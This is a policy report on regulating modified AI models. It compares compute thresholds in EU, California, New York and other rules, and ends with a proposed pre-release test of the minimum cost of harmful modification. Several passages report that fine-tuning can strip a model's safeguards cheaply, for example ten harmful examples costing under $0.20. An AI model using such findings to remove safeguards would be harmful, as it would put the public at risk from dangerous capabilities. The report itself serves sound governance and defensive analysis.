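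At smaller scales, the link between cost and performance is weak. The seven models that Chung and Du compared had similar average accuracy, but the most expensive cost nearly 230 times as much as the cheapest. In Davidson and colleagues' study, learning to use tools took a hundredth as much compute as further training on scientific papers, but it produced a larger gain than the gain on science questions from training on the papers.

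A model that cost a lot to modify has therefore probably become better at something, though that may be a harmless skill such as customer service. Low spending is only weak evidence that a model has not improved, because someone else may already have paid to find the method or to train the teacher model. A spending threshold could help a regulator notice a laboratory developing a new ability, but a model below it could still be dangerous.

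Many of those laboratories already exceed a training-compute threshold, and counting post-training compute would not always put the others over it. For example, the Claude models below 10^26 FLOP stay below it even with post-training included. A separate threshold for post-training might still be informative about these models, depending on how much of their compute went to post-training, which Anthropic has not published.

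### More capability with no modification

A model can also do more without any change to its weights. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that planned laws in Europe, the United States, Britain and China largely assumed that more pretraining was the way to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to "reasoning" at the time of use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists several ways to use more computation on an answer, including reasoning step by step, choosing the best of many attempts and looking up documents. None of these adds to training compute or modification spending.

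Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for how much this helps. Increasing the computation per answer tenfold often improves performance about as much as increasing pretraining compute by a factor of three to ten. In orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective training compute = pretraining compute + 0.7 × increase in compute per answer

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would then perform like one trained with about 10^27 if it used 10,000 times the usual computation per answer, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The example model, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would need only about 52 times the usual computation per answer to match a model at California's threshold of 10^26.

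Ord warns against relying too much on such formulas. Extra computation helps most where a program or a person can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and much less elsewhere. Many techniques also stop helping beyond a certain amount of computation. Laboratories have been raising that limit, though, and OpenAI showed o3 making use of 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model.

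The cost of this computation can protect against misuse. Suppose an ordinary answer costs one cent and a dangerous project needs a thousand answers, each using 10,000 times the usual computation. The answers would cost $100,000, even if removing the model's safeguards cost less than $10. Ord argues that open-weight models would become less dangerous if every user had to pay for this much computation to get their best performance. An assessor who estimated only the cost of modifying such a model would overstate the danger, so the estimate would also need to include the cost of running it.

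Including computation at the time of use in a threshold is difficult because the total would depend on both the model and what each user does with it. Ord suggests that a rule might instead cover all models above 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, plus those above a lower figure, such as 10^24, whose post-training lets them benefit from much more computation per answer. This rule would be more complicated and leave more room for dispute. It would also depend on what the post-training achieves, and the amount of compute used for post-training would be a poor guide to that. For example, s1 performs better with more computation per answer, but took only seven GPU-hours to tune.

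## How do existing laws treat modified models?

Under the laws in force in December 2026, a modifier's duties depend mainly on who the modifier is and how much compute the modification took, and much less on what the modified model can do. The European Union has a numerical test for people who modify someone else's model. California counts later training toward a model's total compute, but the law's wording leaves some doubt about which company owes the duties. American lawmakers also tried tests based on dollars, but California's governor vetoed one and New York repealed the other.

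### Europe: changes by the original developer

The AI Act has two levels of duty for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. A provider, meaning whoever puts a model on the European market under its own name, generally has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Article 51 applies the 10^25 FLOP threshold for this upper level to cumulative compute. Under Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, that total includes compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

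The recital mentions only work done before deployment. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), however, anything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pretraining run, including after release, counts as development of the same model. Providers therefore have to keep a running total of compute, and they have two weeks to notify the Commission once they cross the threshold or learn that they will. If the example model's developer used 4 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning a year after release, the total would reach 1.03 × 10^25 and the model would move to the upper level.

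The total includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, even data the developer discards, unless the data is public. It can leave out failed experiments, the training of reward models and the training of a teacher model used for distillation. Excluding the teacher is hard to reconcile with the Commission's broad idea of a single model. If a provider distils its own frontier model into a small one, the small model might count as a later stage of the frontier model, with all its duties, or as a new model with a very low total. The guidelines mention distillation in both contexts and leave the question open.

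### Europe: changes by someone else

A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The Commission expects a modification of that size to use a lot of new data, which matters for copyright, and to change systemic risk in ways the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee". It chose a fraction over a fixed number because the same tuning data takes more compute on a larger model. Ten million tokens take 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP on a model with 8 billion parameters and 4.2 × 10^18 on one with 70 billion. For ordinary fine-tuning, the number of parameters cancels out:

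(6 × parameters × tuning tokens) / (6 × parameters × original tokens) = tuning tokens / original tokens

The test therefore amounts to whether the modifier trained on more than a third as much text as the original developer did. The example model's threshold of five trillion tokens would apply to a model of any size pretrained on the same amount of text.

Very few modifiers come near that threshold. If an outside company had turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1 at the price DeepSeek reported, it would have spent about 5% of V3's reported training cost, and the result would still have been one of the best-known reasoning models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the test and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and presents this as a way to let most developers build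 on existing models without excessive regulation.

An earlier draft would have set a much stricter, fixed trigger of around 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to the law firm MHC's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. That is roughly $6,000 of chip time at the speed and rent assumed earlier. The final trigger for the example model is 700 times higher.

Instead of counting compute, the Commission could have measured how much a modification changes a model's capabilities or individual answers. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, a study written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, described both this approach and indirect measures such as compute and data. The Commission said in 2025 that the series containing this study had informed the guidelines. It chose compute for the indicative test because providers, including small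 ones, can estimate it fairly easily.

At the lower level, a modifier who becomes a provider must prepare documentation, a copyright policy and a data summary, but these need to cover only the modification and its new data. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. At the upper level, if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the duties to assess and reduce that risk. The guidelines don't specify whether, or how far, those duties are limited to the change.

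It isn't always clear who counts as the modifier. When a customer tunes a model through a company's API, the company itself might, because the Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor.

### When nobody knows the original figure

If the original developer hasn't published the model's training compute and the modifier can't estimate it, the Commission uses a third of a legal threshold instead of a third of the actual figure. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25 FLOP. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose.

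| Base model | Training compute | Trigger if the figure is known | Trigger if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example model | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| A frontier model | 5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| A larger frontier model | 2 × 10^26 | 6.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

For the example model, not knowing the figure lowers the trigger by a factor of 63, from about $4.3 million of chip time to about $68,000, even though the modification and its risks are the same. The gap is so wide because training compute for models without systemic risk can range from about 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, and the fallback assumes the bottom of that range.

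The fallback should apply less often than this suggests, since anyone who knows a model's parameter count and number of training tokens can estimate its training compute. But it creates odd incentives, because a developer that keeps its token count secret exposes its customers to a much lower trigger, and a modifier close to that trigger has good reason to find a plausible estimate.

Neither trigger covers tampering that uses little compute. The lowest trigger in the table is 110 times higher than the 3 × 10^20 FLOP used to remove safeguards in the earlier example. If the original model has systemic risk, its provider is probably responsible for anticipating such tampering, because the provider must assess risks throughout the model's life. The Commission's reason for the one-third rule is that only very large modifications are unforeseeable, which implies that a provider should foresee small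 ones. The Commission also does not let a provider avoid the upper level by pointing to safeguards, because it considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk.

For models at the upper level, European law therefore comes fairly close to the idea of a minimum cost of harmful modification, though it sets no figure. The example model is below 10^25 FLOP, so its provider owes no such assessment unless the model matches the most advanced ones in capability or the Commission designates it. The Commission can designate a model, whatever its compute, if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

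### European enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

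Fines may take longer. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) described procedural rules that were still in draft in October. The delays in the EU's AI Omnibus concern high-risk systems, such as AI built into regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The one-third rule appears unchanged, and the European Commission's page for the guidelines has the July 2025 version.

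The guidelines are not binding. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. A modifier whose compute use falls below the one-third threshold could therefore still count as a provider if the change was significant enough.

Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Commission applies that deadline to a model's whole lifecycle and treats the provider's later changes as part of the same model. A developer can therefore apparently keep improving a model released in June 2025 under the 2027 deadline, but a newly trained model does not get the extra time.

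### California: whose compute counts?

California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers". The law defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power.

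Suppose a small company tunes another firm's 2 × 10^26 FLOP model using 10^19 FLOP. The tuned model is a frontier model because its total compute includes the original training. But the small company has used only a ten-millionth of the compute required to be a frontier developer, so on the most natural reading it is not one and has no obligations under the law.

A lawyer could argue for a wider reading, in which the original training run counts towards the tuner's own total, because the specification that a frontier developer has to meet counts that run. Under this reading, every business that tuned a frontier model would have to publish a transparency report before releasing the result and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, describes the test in terms of cumulative compute but doesn't specify whose compute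 counts.

The narrow reading fits the text better because it gives effect to the words about what the person "has used". It also agrees with the legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The cumulative clause still has an effect under this reading. For example, a developer that pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning reaches 1.1 × 10^26, so the law covers it.

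But the narrow reading leaves a gap when two companies share the work. If one trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another tunes it with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and the result is a frontier model. Neither company used 10^26 FLOP itself, so the model has no frontier developer and nobody has to report on it.

Companies covered by the law must publish a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. The law sets no numerical threshold for what counts as substantial. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, describe in their own safety frameworks how they decide this.

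The law may also address cheap tampering through the original developer's duties. "Deploying" a model includes making it available for others to modify, and the catastrophic risks that large developers must address include foreseeable harm to which their deployment materially contributes. A large company that publishes a frontier model's weights might therefore have to consider what others could do with them. But it would only have to explain how it assesses and manages the risk, and the law doesn't limit how easy a model may be to modify.

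By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Those criteria favour compute over a minimum cost. Any recommendation would take effect only if the legislature acted on it. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators removed that power while narrowing the bill to meet opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025).

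### Two tests based on dollars

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, was clearer about who was responsible for a modified model. According to the same committee's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), the June 2024 version made anyone who tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP the developer of the resulting model. The final text, in AGORA's copy of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, added the condition that the tuning cost more than $10 million at average cloud prices.

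At 2024 prices, the $10 million condition would hardly have mattered. Using 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have cost about $21 million by Heim and Koessler's estimate, or about $61 million at the rent and speed assumed earlier. That rent would have to fall from $2.95 to below 48 cents an hour before the condition excluded anyone who met the compute test. The condition's main effect would have come later, by keeping smaller companies outside the bill's scope as computing got cheaper. That fits the committee's assurance in its June analysis that the bill would not create exorbitant costs for startups, though the analysis predates the condition and doesn't explain it. Inside Global Tech noted that a state agency could also have changed the compute figure starting in 2027.

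Below the trigger, the original developer remained responsible for the tuned model, as Mowshowitz explained in *Guide to SB 1047*. The bill's June version defined post-training modification broadly enough to include removing safeguards and giving a model new tools. It required developers to put protections against unsafe modification in place before training began. These rules addressed cheap tampering much more directly than current law does, but they alarmed people who publish open weights and can't control the copies.

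The fine-tuning test also had a gap, because it applied only when the starting model was already covered, meaning that its training had used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. A company that started from a model just below either threshold would not have met the test, however much it spent on fine-tuning.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. His objection applies to any threshold based on cost or compute, including the one in the law he signed a year later. That law keeps the 10^26 threshold but requires much less of the companies above it.

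New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally covered distilled models. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, the Act defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute, or any model distilled from such a model. It applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million on all their frontier models combined.

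The $5 million floor alone would have excluded nearly all known distillation by outsiders, such as Alpaca and NovaSky's model, which cost only hundreds of dollars. The $100 million total would have excluded almost everyone else. For example, a startup that spent $6 million distilling a frontier model would have made a frontier model without becoming a developer the law covered. In practice, the clause would have applied mostly to large laboratories distilling their own models.

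Hochul signed the Act on condition that the legislature amend it, and the final version of March 2026 dropped both the distillation clause and the dollar tests. Cooley attributes the changes mainly to alignment with California, whose law has neither. That explanation doesn't address whether distilled models are dangerous. Under the final Act, a distilled model has to exceed 10^26 operations to be covered, like any other model.

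New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act copies California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, so the doubt about who counts as the developer probably carries over. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

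### Federal and Asian rules

No US federal statute sets a threshold for modified models. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, but Cooley notes that both states' laws remain in force until Congress or the courts act. The 10^25 FLOP threshold that Sacks criticised in November is only a proposal.

Biden's Executive Order 14110, an earlier federal measure, came closer than any of these laws to tracking the minimum cost of a harmful modification. It defined the models of concern to include those that "could be easily modified to exhibit" a high level of performance at seriously dangerous tasks, even if their developers had installed safeguards. But the order did not define "easily", and its reporting rules relied on the 10^26 threshold until officials could write better ones. Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Biden administration also issued export controls that month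 on the weights of closed models above 10^26 operations. These controls exempted published weights, and the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule containing them.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, attaches safety duties to systems with at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. "Cumulative" suggests that later tuning counts, but the Act itself has no equivalent of Europe's one-third rule. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to companies that offer such services to the public, however much compute they used. The measures' rules on training data cover both pretraining and "optimisation training". A company that cheaply tunes an open-weight model and offers it to the Chinese public therefore has duties it would not have in Europe or California. These duties do not apply to someone who tunes a model without offering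 it to the public.

### One modification under each rule

Suppose a company uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP to tune a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. At the rent and speed assumed earlier, the original training cost about $410 million and the tuning about $82 million. Only a well-funded laboratory could do this, and the result might be much more capable than the original. If the company did not develop the original model but knows how much compute was used to train it, SB 1047 is the only one of the European and American rules discussed here that would clearly have covered the tuning. Someone who spent $100 removing the same model's safeguards would have no duties under any of these rules, except on the wider reading of the definitions in California and New York.

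| Rule | Status in December 2026 | If another company does the tuning | If the original developer does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, original compute known | In force | Probably not a provider, because the tuning took a fifth of the original compute | Covered, as part of the same model |
| EU, original compute unknown | In force | A provider with systemic-risk duties, because the tuning took 12 times the fallback trigger | Does not arise, since the developer knows the figure |
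| California, SB 53 | In force | Probably not covered, because the company used less than 10^26 FLOP itself | Covered, with a new transparency report if the change is substantial |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | In force from 1 January 2027 | Probably the same as in California | Same as in California |
| New York, RAISE Act as first signed | Amended in March 2026 | Probably not covered, because the tuning is not distillation and cost less than $100 million | Covered |
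| California, SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Covered as a new model, because the tuning exceeded both 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million | Covered |

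## How could a threshold on post-training be written?

A lawmaker who wants to cover modified models has to choose what triggers the duties, and each choice creates different incentives for developers. The simplest option is to keep a compute threshold for the original model and decide how much later training counts towards it. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, and they published their calculation of that figure.

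### Where the 15% comes from

Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to separate ordinary fine-tuning from general training under another name. They put the line at the smallest amount of extra training that would detectably improve a model's general ability. For this they used the Chinchilla scaling law, which Jordan Hoffmann and co-authors published in 2022. In the form they use, a model's loss falls slowly as training compute C rises:

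loss ∝ C^(−0.15)

The loss in the Chinchilla data has a standard deviation of about 1%, so an observer needs to see a fall of about 2% to be 95% sure that a model has really improved. If C′ is the compute needed for that fall, then

(C′ / C)^(−0.15) = 0.98

C′ / C = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The developer therefore needs 14.4% more compute, which Pistillo and Villalobos round up to 15% to avoid false alarms.

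This figure is based on the smallest fall in loss that researchers can reliably detect, and does not measure danger. If they could reliably detect a fall of 1%, the same calculation would give a threshold of 7%, although no model would have become more dangerous. The threshold also depends on the exponent, and at the original detection limit it would be 22% with an exponent of 0.10 instead of 0.15.

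The calculation assumes that the extra compute pays for more of the same kind of training. That is true of continued pretraining, where the model keeps predicting general text. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at reasoning with almost no change in loss, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 showed, and narrow tuning can improve one skill while making general predictions worse. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves compare three families of tuned models with their base models and find that tuning can matter a great deal, particularly on narrow tasks, even though it took less than 10% of the training compute in every case. They also mention UL2R, a method that can drastically improve performance with 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute. Their threshold would not cover any of these.

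The main attraction of the 15% rule is that it would affect very few people. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, far too many for a regulator to follow. But Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 15% of a 10^26 FLOP run would cost over $15 million. They would count repeated rounds of tuning together, so a developer could not avoid the rule by splitting up the work. However, because additions below 15% don't count, a developer could train a model to just under 10^26 FLOP, add 14%, and stay outside the rules with a total of almost 1.14 × 10^26.

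### Discounts for distillation and expansion

Developers can also save compute by distilling an existing "teacher" model into a new one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that the distilled model can match its teacher's abilities with as little as a tenth of the compute. They suggest either lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in Europe, or covering any distilled model whose teacher exceeded the ordinary threshold.

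The small distilled model in the earlier comparison took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below even the lowered European threshold. A rule based on the teacher's compute would cover it, and would also cover a developer who trains a large teacher, never releases it, and sells only the student. But the rule could also cover a great deal of harmless work. If the Gemini model that taught s1 exceeded the threshold, whoever trained s1 would have a frontier developer's duties, and so would anyone who later trained a model on the same published answers. Many modifiers also have no way to find out how much compute the teacher took.

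In model expansion, a developer adds new, untrained parameters to a trained model, so the larger model starts with some learning already done. Pistillo and Villalobos cite savings of 20% to 76% in training computation. They suggest thresholds for expanded models of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in Europe, or 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest savings. They would also count unusually heavy computation at the time of use. Ord addresses this more simply, with a lower threshold for models trained to benefit from such computation.

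All these discounts rest on rough estimates, because the experiments behind them were not designed to measure savings. The distilled models that Pistillo and Villalobos cite saved between 60% and 98% of the compute. A regulator would have to revise the figures as methods improved. Developers would also gain by describing distillation or expansion as ordinary training, which has the higher threshold.

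### Which modifiers should have duties?

Unlike the rules discussed so far, which start from a quantity of compute, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) starts from the people who modify models. It proposes regulating a downstream modifier only if two conditions are met. The modification must have raised risk to an unacceptable level, or be likely enough to have done so, and duties on the modifier must meaningfully reduce that risk beyond what the original developer's duties achieve.

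A regulator can't observe either condition directly, so it needs criteria to stand in for them. Williams and colleagues say an ideal criterion would predict risk well, be easy to measure, be hard to game and not cover too many people. None of the criteria they compare meets all four requirements. The table follows their comparison for each criterion's advantages and gaps, and adds the behaviour that the criterion would probably encourage.

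| Trigger | Advantage | What it misses | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money or compute spent on the modification | Easy to measure | Cheap removal of safeguards | Stopping just below the threshold |
| Amount of tuning data | Easy to measure | Harmful tuning on a few examples | Using fewer, better examples |
| Kind of tuning data, such as material on biological weapons | Targets some dangerous training directly | Changes made without such data | Labelling hazardous material as ordinary biology |
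| Type of modification, such as altering safeguards | Fairly good guide to some risks | Techniques that the rule does not list | Switching to those techniques |
| Measured gain in capability | Good guide to some risks | Anything the tests leave out | Testing less thoroughly |
| Size of the company | Easy to measure | Dangerous changes by individuals and small groups | Moving the work to a small subsidiary |

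A threshold based on capability comes closest to what a regulator cares about, but the modified model can't be tested until it exists, so a modifier can't be sure in advance whether the rule will apply. An ordinary capability test would also miss the removal of refusals, because removing them adds no knowledge.

Williams and colleagues would combine several criteria in three questions:

1. Is the original model already subject to regulation? If not, the modifier has no duties.
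2. Has the modifier knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way? If so, duties apply.
3. Does the modifier have any other reason to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk? If so, duties apply here too.

For the third question, regulators could list warning signs, such as an explicit warning from the original developer, a much better score on tasks used in high-risk fields, and the use of substantial compute. As an illustration, Williams and colleagues suggest starting the compute figure at 10% of the threshold that brings original models into scope. Europe's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so the figure would be 10^24 FLOP, or about $2 million of chip time at the rent and speed assumed earlier. For a frontier model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, that is 2% of the original compute, compared with one third under Europe's current test.

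A modifier in scope would have to register with the authorities and show either that the change does not raise risk to an unacceptable level or that new precautions deal with the risk.

The second question concerns what the modifier did, not what it cost, so this design can cover cheap tampering without also covering every student who tunes a model. But it leaves out an unregulated small model that someone tunes heavily in a hazardous field, although Williams and colleagues accept that such a model could in theory be dangerous. It also leaves out people who weaken safeguards without noticing, unless one of the other warning signs applies. The third question depends on modifiers judging their own work, which is another weakness.

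Williams and colleagues don't recommend adopting these duties yet. They would start with voluntary guidance and rules requiring original developers to plan for modification. They would regulate modifiers only if modified models still caused enough harm. When they wrote, verifiable cases of such harm were "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

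### Judging a change by its effects

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose a different combination of compute and risk tests for European law. A modifier would become a provider either by using more than a third of the original compute or by making a change that a "consequence scan" shows to carry major risks. The scan draws on failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a product could fail and rank them by severity, frequency and ease of detection. Tuning a model on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the scan, but tuning it on hate speech would not, however little compute it took.

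Hacker and Holweg considered requiring full tests of every tuned model, but thought this too burdensome for companies that only adapt someone else's work. Their scan is lighter, but it covers a wide range of harms. For example, they would treat tuning as substantial if a company tuned a model on news reports and the model then falsely accused a real person of a crime. Their proposal would probably affect many more businesses than the three questions of Williams and colleagues, which concern only regulated models and unacceptable risks. A company that scans its own work also has a reason not to be thorough.

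Regulators of aircraft and medicines already sort changes by their effects rather than their cost. As Williams and colleagues describe, an aircraft design needs a type certificate before commercial use, and a company that wants to modify the design needs a supplemental one. A company that wants to fit fuel-saving wingtips, for example, must test how they affect the whole aircraft. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on properties such as weight, balance, structural strength or reliability, while a very extensive redesign may need a new type certificate. European and British medicines regulators let manufacturers make minor changes with a notification, but require advance approval for changes that could affect a drug's safety, quality or effectiveness.

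AI regulators would find this harder to apply. An aviation authority has already approved the original aircraft and can compare the modified one with it, whereas AI developers in Europe and California don't need approval to release a model. Aircraft engineers can also usually tell beforehand which changes are minor, but Hacker and Holweg point out that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour widely and unexpectedly. Regulators therefore can't reliably identify minor changes by counting training examples or altered weights.

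Rules like those on chemicals may suit companies that sell fine-tuning through an API. European suppliers of ingredients for explosives must check that buyers have a legitimate purpose, and must report suspicious purchases. Williams and colleagues suggest similar checks on customers who want to modify a model significantly. These checks would not cover people who download a model's weights and modify it themselves.

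### Setting a minimum cost before release

A rule based on the minimum cost of a harmful modification would apply while the original developer still controls the weights. Before publishing them, the developer would have to show that certain harmful modifications would cost more than a set amount.

Henderson and Mitchell (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed training models so that they are hard to adapt to harmful tasks but still easy to adapt to useful ones. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) distinguishes two standards of resistance to harmful adaptation. A model has strong resistance if no amount of harmful training succeeds, and weak resistance if success costs more than the attacker can spend. Since enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, a law could realistically require only weak resistance, and would have to specify how large an attacker's budget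 to assume.

No published proposal appears to set such a budget in law. The closest is a voluntary framework by Tse and colleagues, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. It sorts models into three zones by risk. Developers can publish a model's full weights if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even allowing for maliciously tuned versions. The framework calls for riskier models to be released in stages or only to approved users, and for models that cross a red line, such as one for biological threats, to be withheld. It does not express these limits as a cost.

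A legal version could work like this:

1. The regulator specifies the abilities that concern it, such as giving a novice meaningful help with a known biological threat.
2. It sets a budget and says which expenses count.
3. Testers with full access to the weights try to produce those abilities within the budget, using a range of methods.
4. If they succeed, the developer may not publish the weights. If they fail, it may.
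5. The developer repeats the tests before releasing a new version that differs materially. Tse and colleagues list changes that should lead to retesting, including new training data, new post-training methods and new abilities to use tools.

The law would have to define the test as a failed attempt to modify the model within a set budget, because testers can never prove that no cheaper method exists. Tse and colleagues describe four levels of resources, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to groups with money, data and expertise comparable to the developer's. The budget should reflect the most capable people likely to try, because ordinary users can download what a better-equipped group has made.

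Whether a model passes could depend on which expenses the test counts. Modifying O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models takes $100 to $200 of computing, but the data might cost tens of thousands of dollars. With a budget of $10,000, similar models would fail if the test counted only computing but might pass if it also counted data, at least until someone published a suitable dataset. Counting data would therefore reward developers for filtering.

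### What would happen to open-weight models?

The most serious objection is that this rule could amount to a ban on publishing the weights of highly capable models. Removing refusals costs very little, so any model that relies on refusals to block a dangerous ability would fail. Casper and colleagues estimate that even tampering that runs for thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost only tens of dollars, and they consider it unclear whether developers can make models resistant enough to tampering to matter.

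More recent work has not removed that doubt. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes tamper-resistant safeguards as promising but early-stage. The new defence in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) still weakens when the attacker trains for longer or more aggressively.

A ban would deprive people of large benefits. Tse and colleagues write that open weights let outside researchers check a developer's claims, hospitals and companies keep sensitive data on their own machines, and defenders adapt models to find security flaws. Open weights also let small firms and poorer countries build on advanced models without depending on a few large companies.

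However, the rule need not affect most open-weight models. A model passes if it lacks the specified abilities and testers can't add them within the budget, even if its refusals are easy to remove. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar exemption in their own design, for anyone modifying a model if its original developer has shown that the model can't pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. A developer whose model fails could still offer limited access. In 2026, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, then Z.AI widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

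*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) raises a different objection, that restricting open weights leaves the underlying weakness in place. It cites an experiment in which fine-tuning a closed OpenAI model on ten harmful examples, through the company's own service, compromised the model's safeguards for less than $0.20. This is a good argument for also testing closed models that customers can fine-tune, but a weaker one for leaving open weights unrestricted, because a company that discovers such an attack on its closed model can improve its screening or close the customer's account.

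A fixed budget also doesn't account for the models that are already available. If people can already download an equally capable model, stopping the release of another does little to protect anyone. Tse and colleagues accept that such a release adds little risk, and would compare each new model with existing ones. But an exemption on these grounds would encourage developers to wait for a less careful competitor to release first. Tse and colleagues also want developers to review the cumulative trend, to guard against the series of small steps that Wallace and colleagues warned about.

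### Two modifications under every design

Suppose a developer has published, or wants to publish, the weights of a frontier model that was trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and so falls under Europe's rules for systemic risk. Without its safeguards, the model could give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. An individual removes those safeguards using 3 × 10^19 FLOP, or about $60 of chip time. A large telecoms company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $16 million, to teach the same model customer service in forty languages, and leaves the safeguards intact.

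Both modifications use less than a third of the original compute, so neither modifier would probably count as a provider under Europe's present test. The original model in the first row of the table is already above the European threshold, so adding to its total would change nothing. The 15% threshold therefore serves as a reporting requirement in that row, which Pistillo and Villalobos also recommend. Neither project uses distillation or expansion, so the discounts for those methods do not apply.

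| Design | Safeguards removed for $60 | Customer-service tuning for $16 million |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of the original compute (Pistillo and Villalobos) | Misses it | Covers it, because the tuning took 16% |
| Three questions (Williams and colleagues) | Covers it, because the individual knowingly altered safeguards | Probably covers it, because the tuning took eight times the illustrative 10^24 FLOP |
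| A third of the compute, or a risky result in a scan (Hacker and Holweg) | Covers it, because an honest scan would find a major risk | Adds no duties, if the scan finds no major risk |
| Type of modification: altered safeguards | Covers it | Adds no duties |
| Measured gain in dangerous capability | Misses it, unless the tests include dangerous requests | Adds no duties |
| Size of the company | Misses it | Covers it |
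| Minimum cost of $10,000, tested before release | Stops the developer from publishing the weights | Adds no duties for the tuning, but leaves the company without weights to download |

Two designs best handle the cheap modification without relying on the individual's honesty or cooperation afterwards, and the telecoms company would fare quite differently under them. Only the minimum-cost rule acts before the weights are released, and it would leave the company worse off. The company could still tune the model through the developer's API, if the developer offered one, but it would have to accept the developer's prices and send its customers' data to someone else's machines.

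## Can the cost of a modification be measured reliably?

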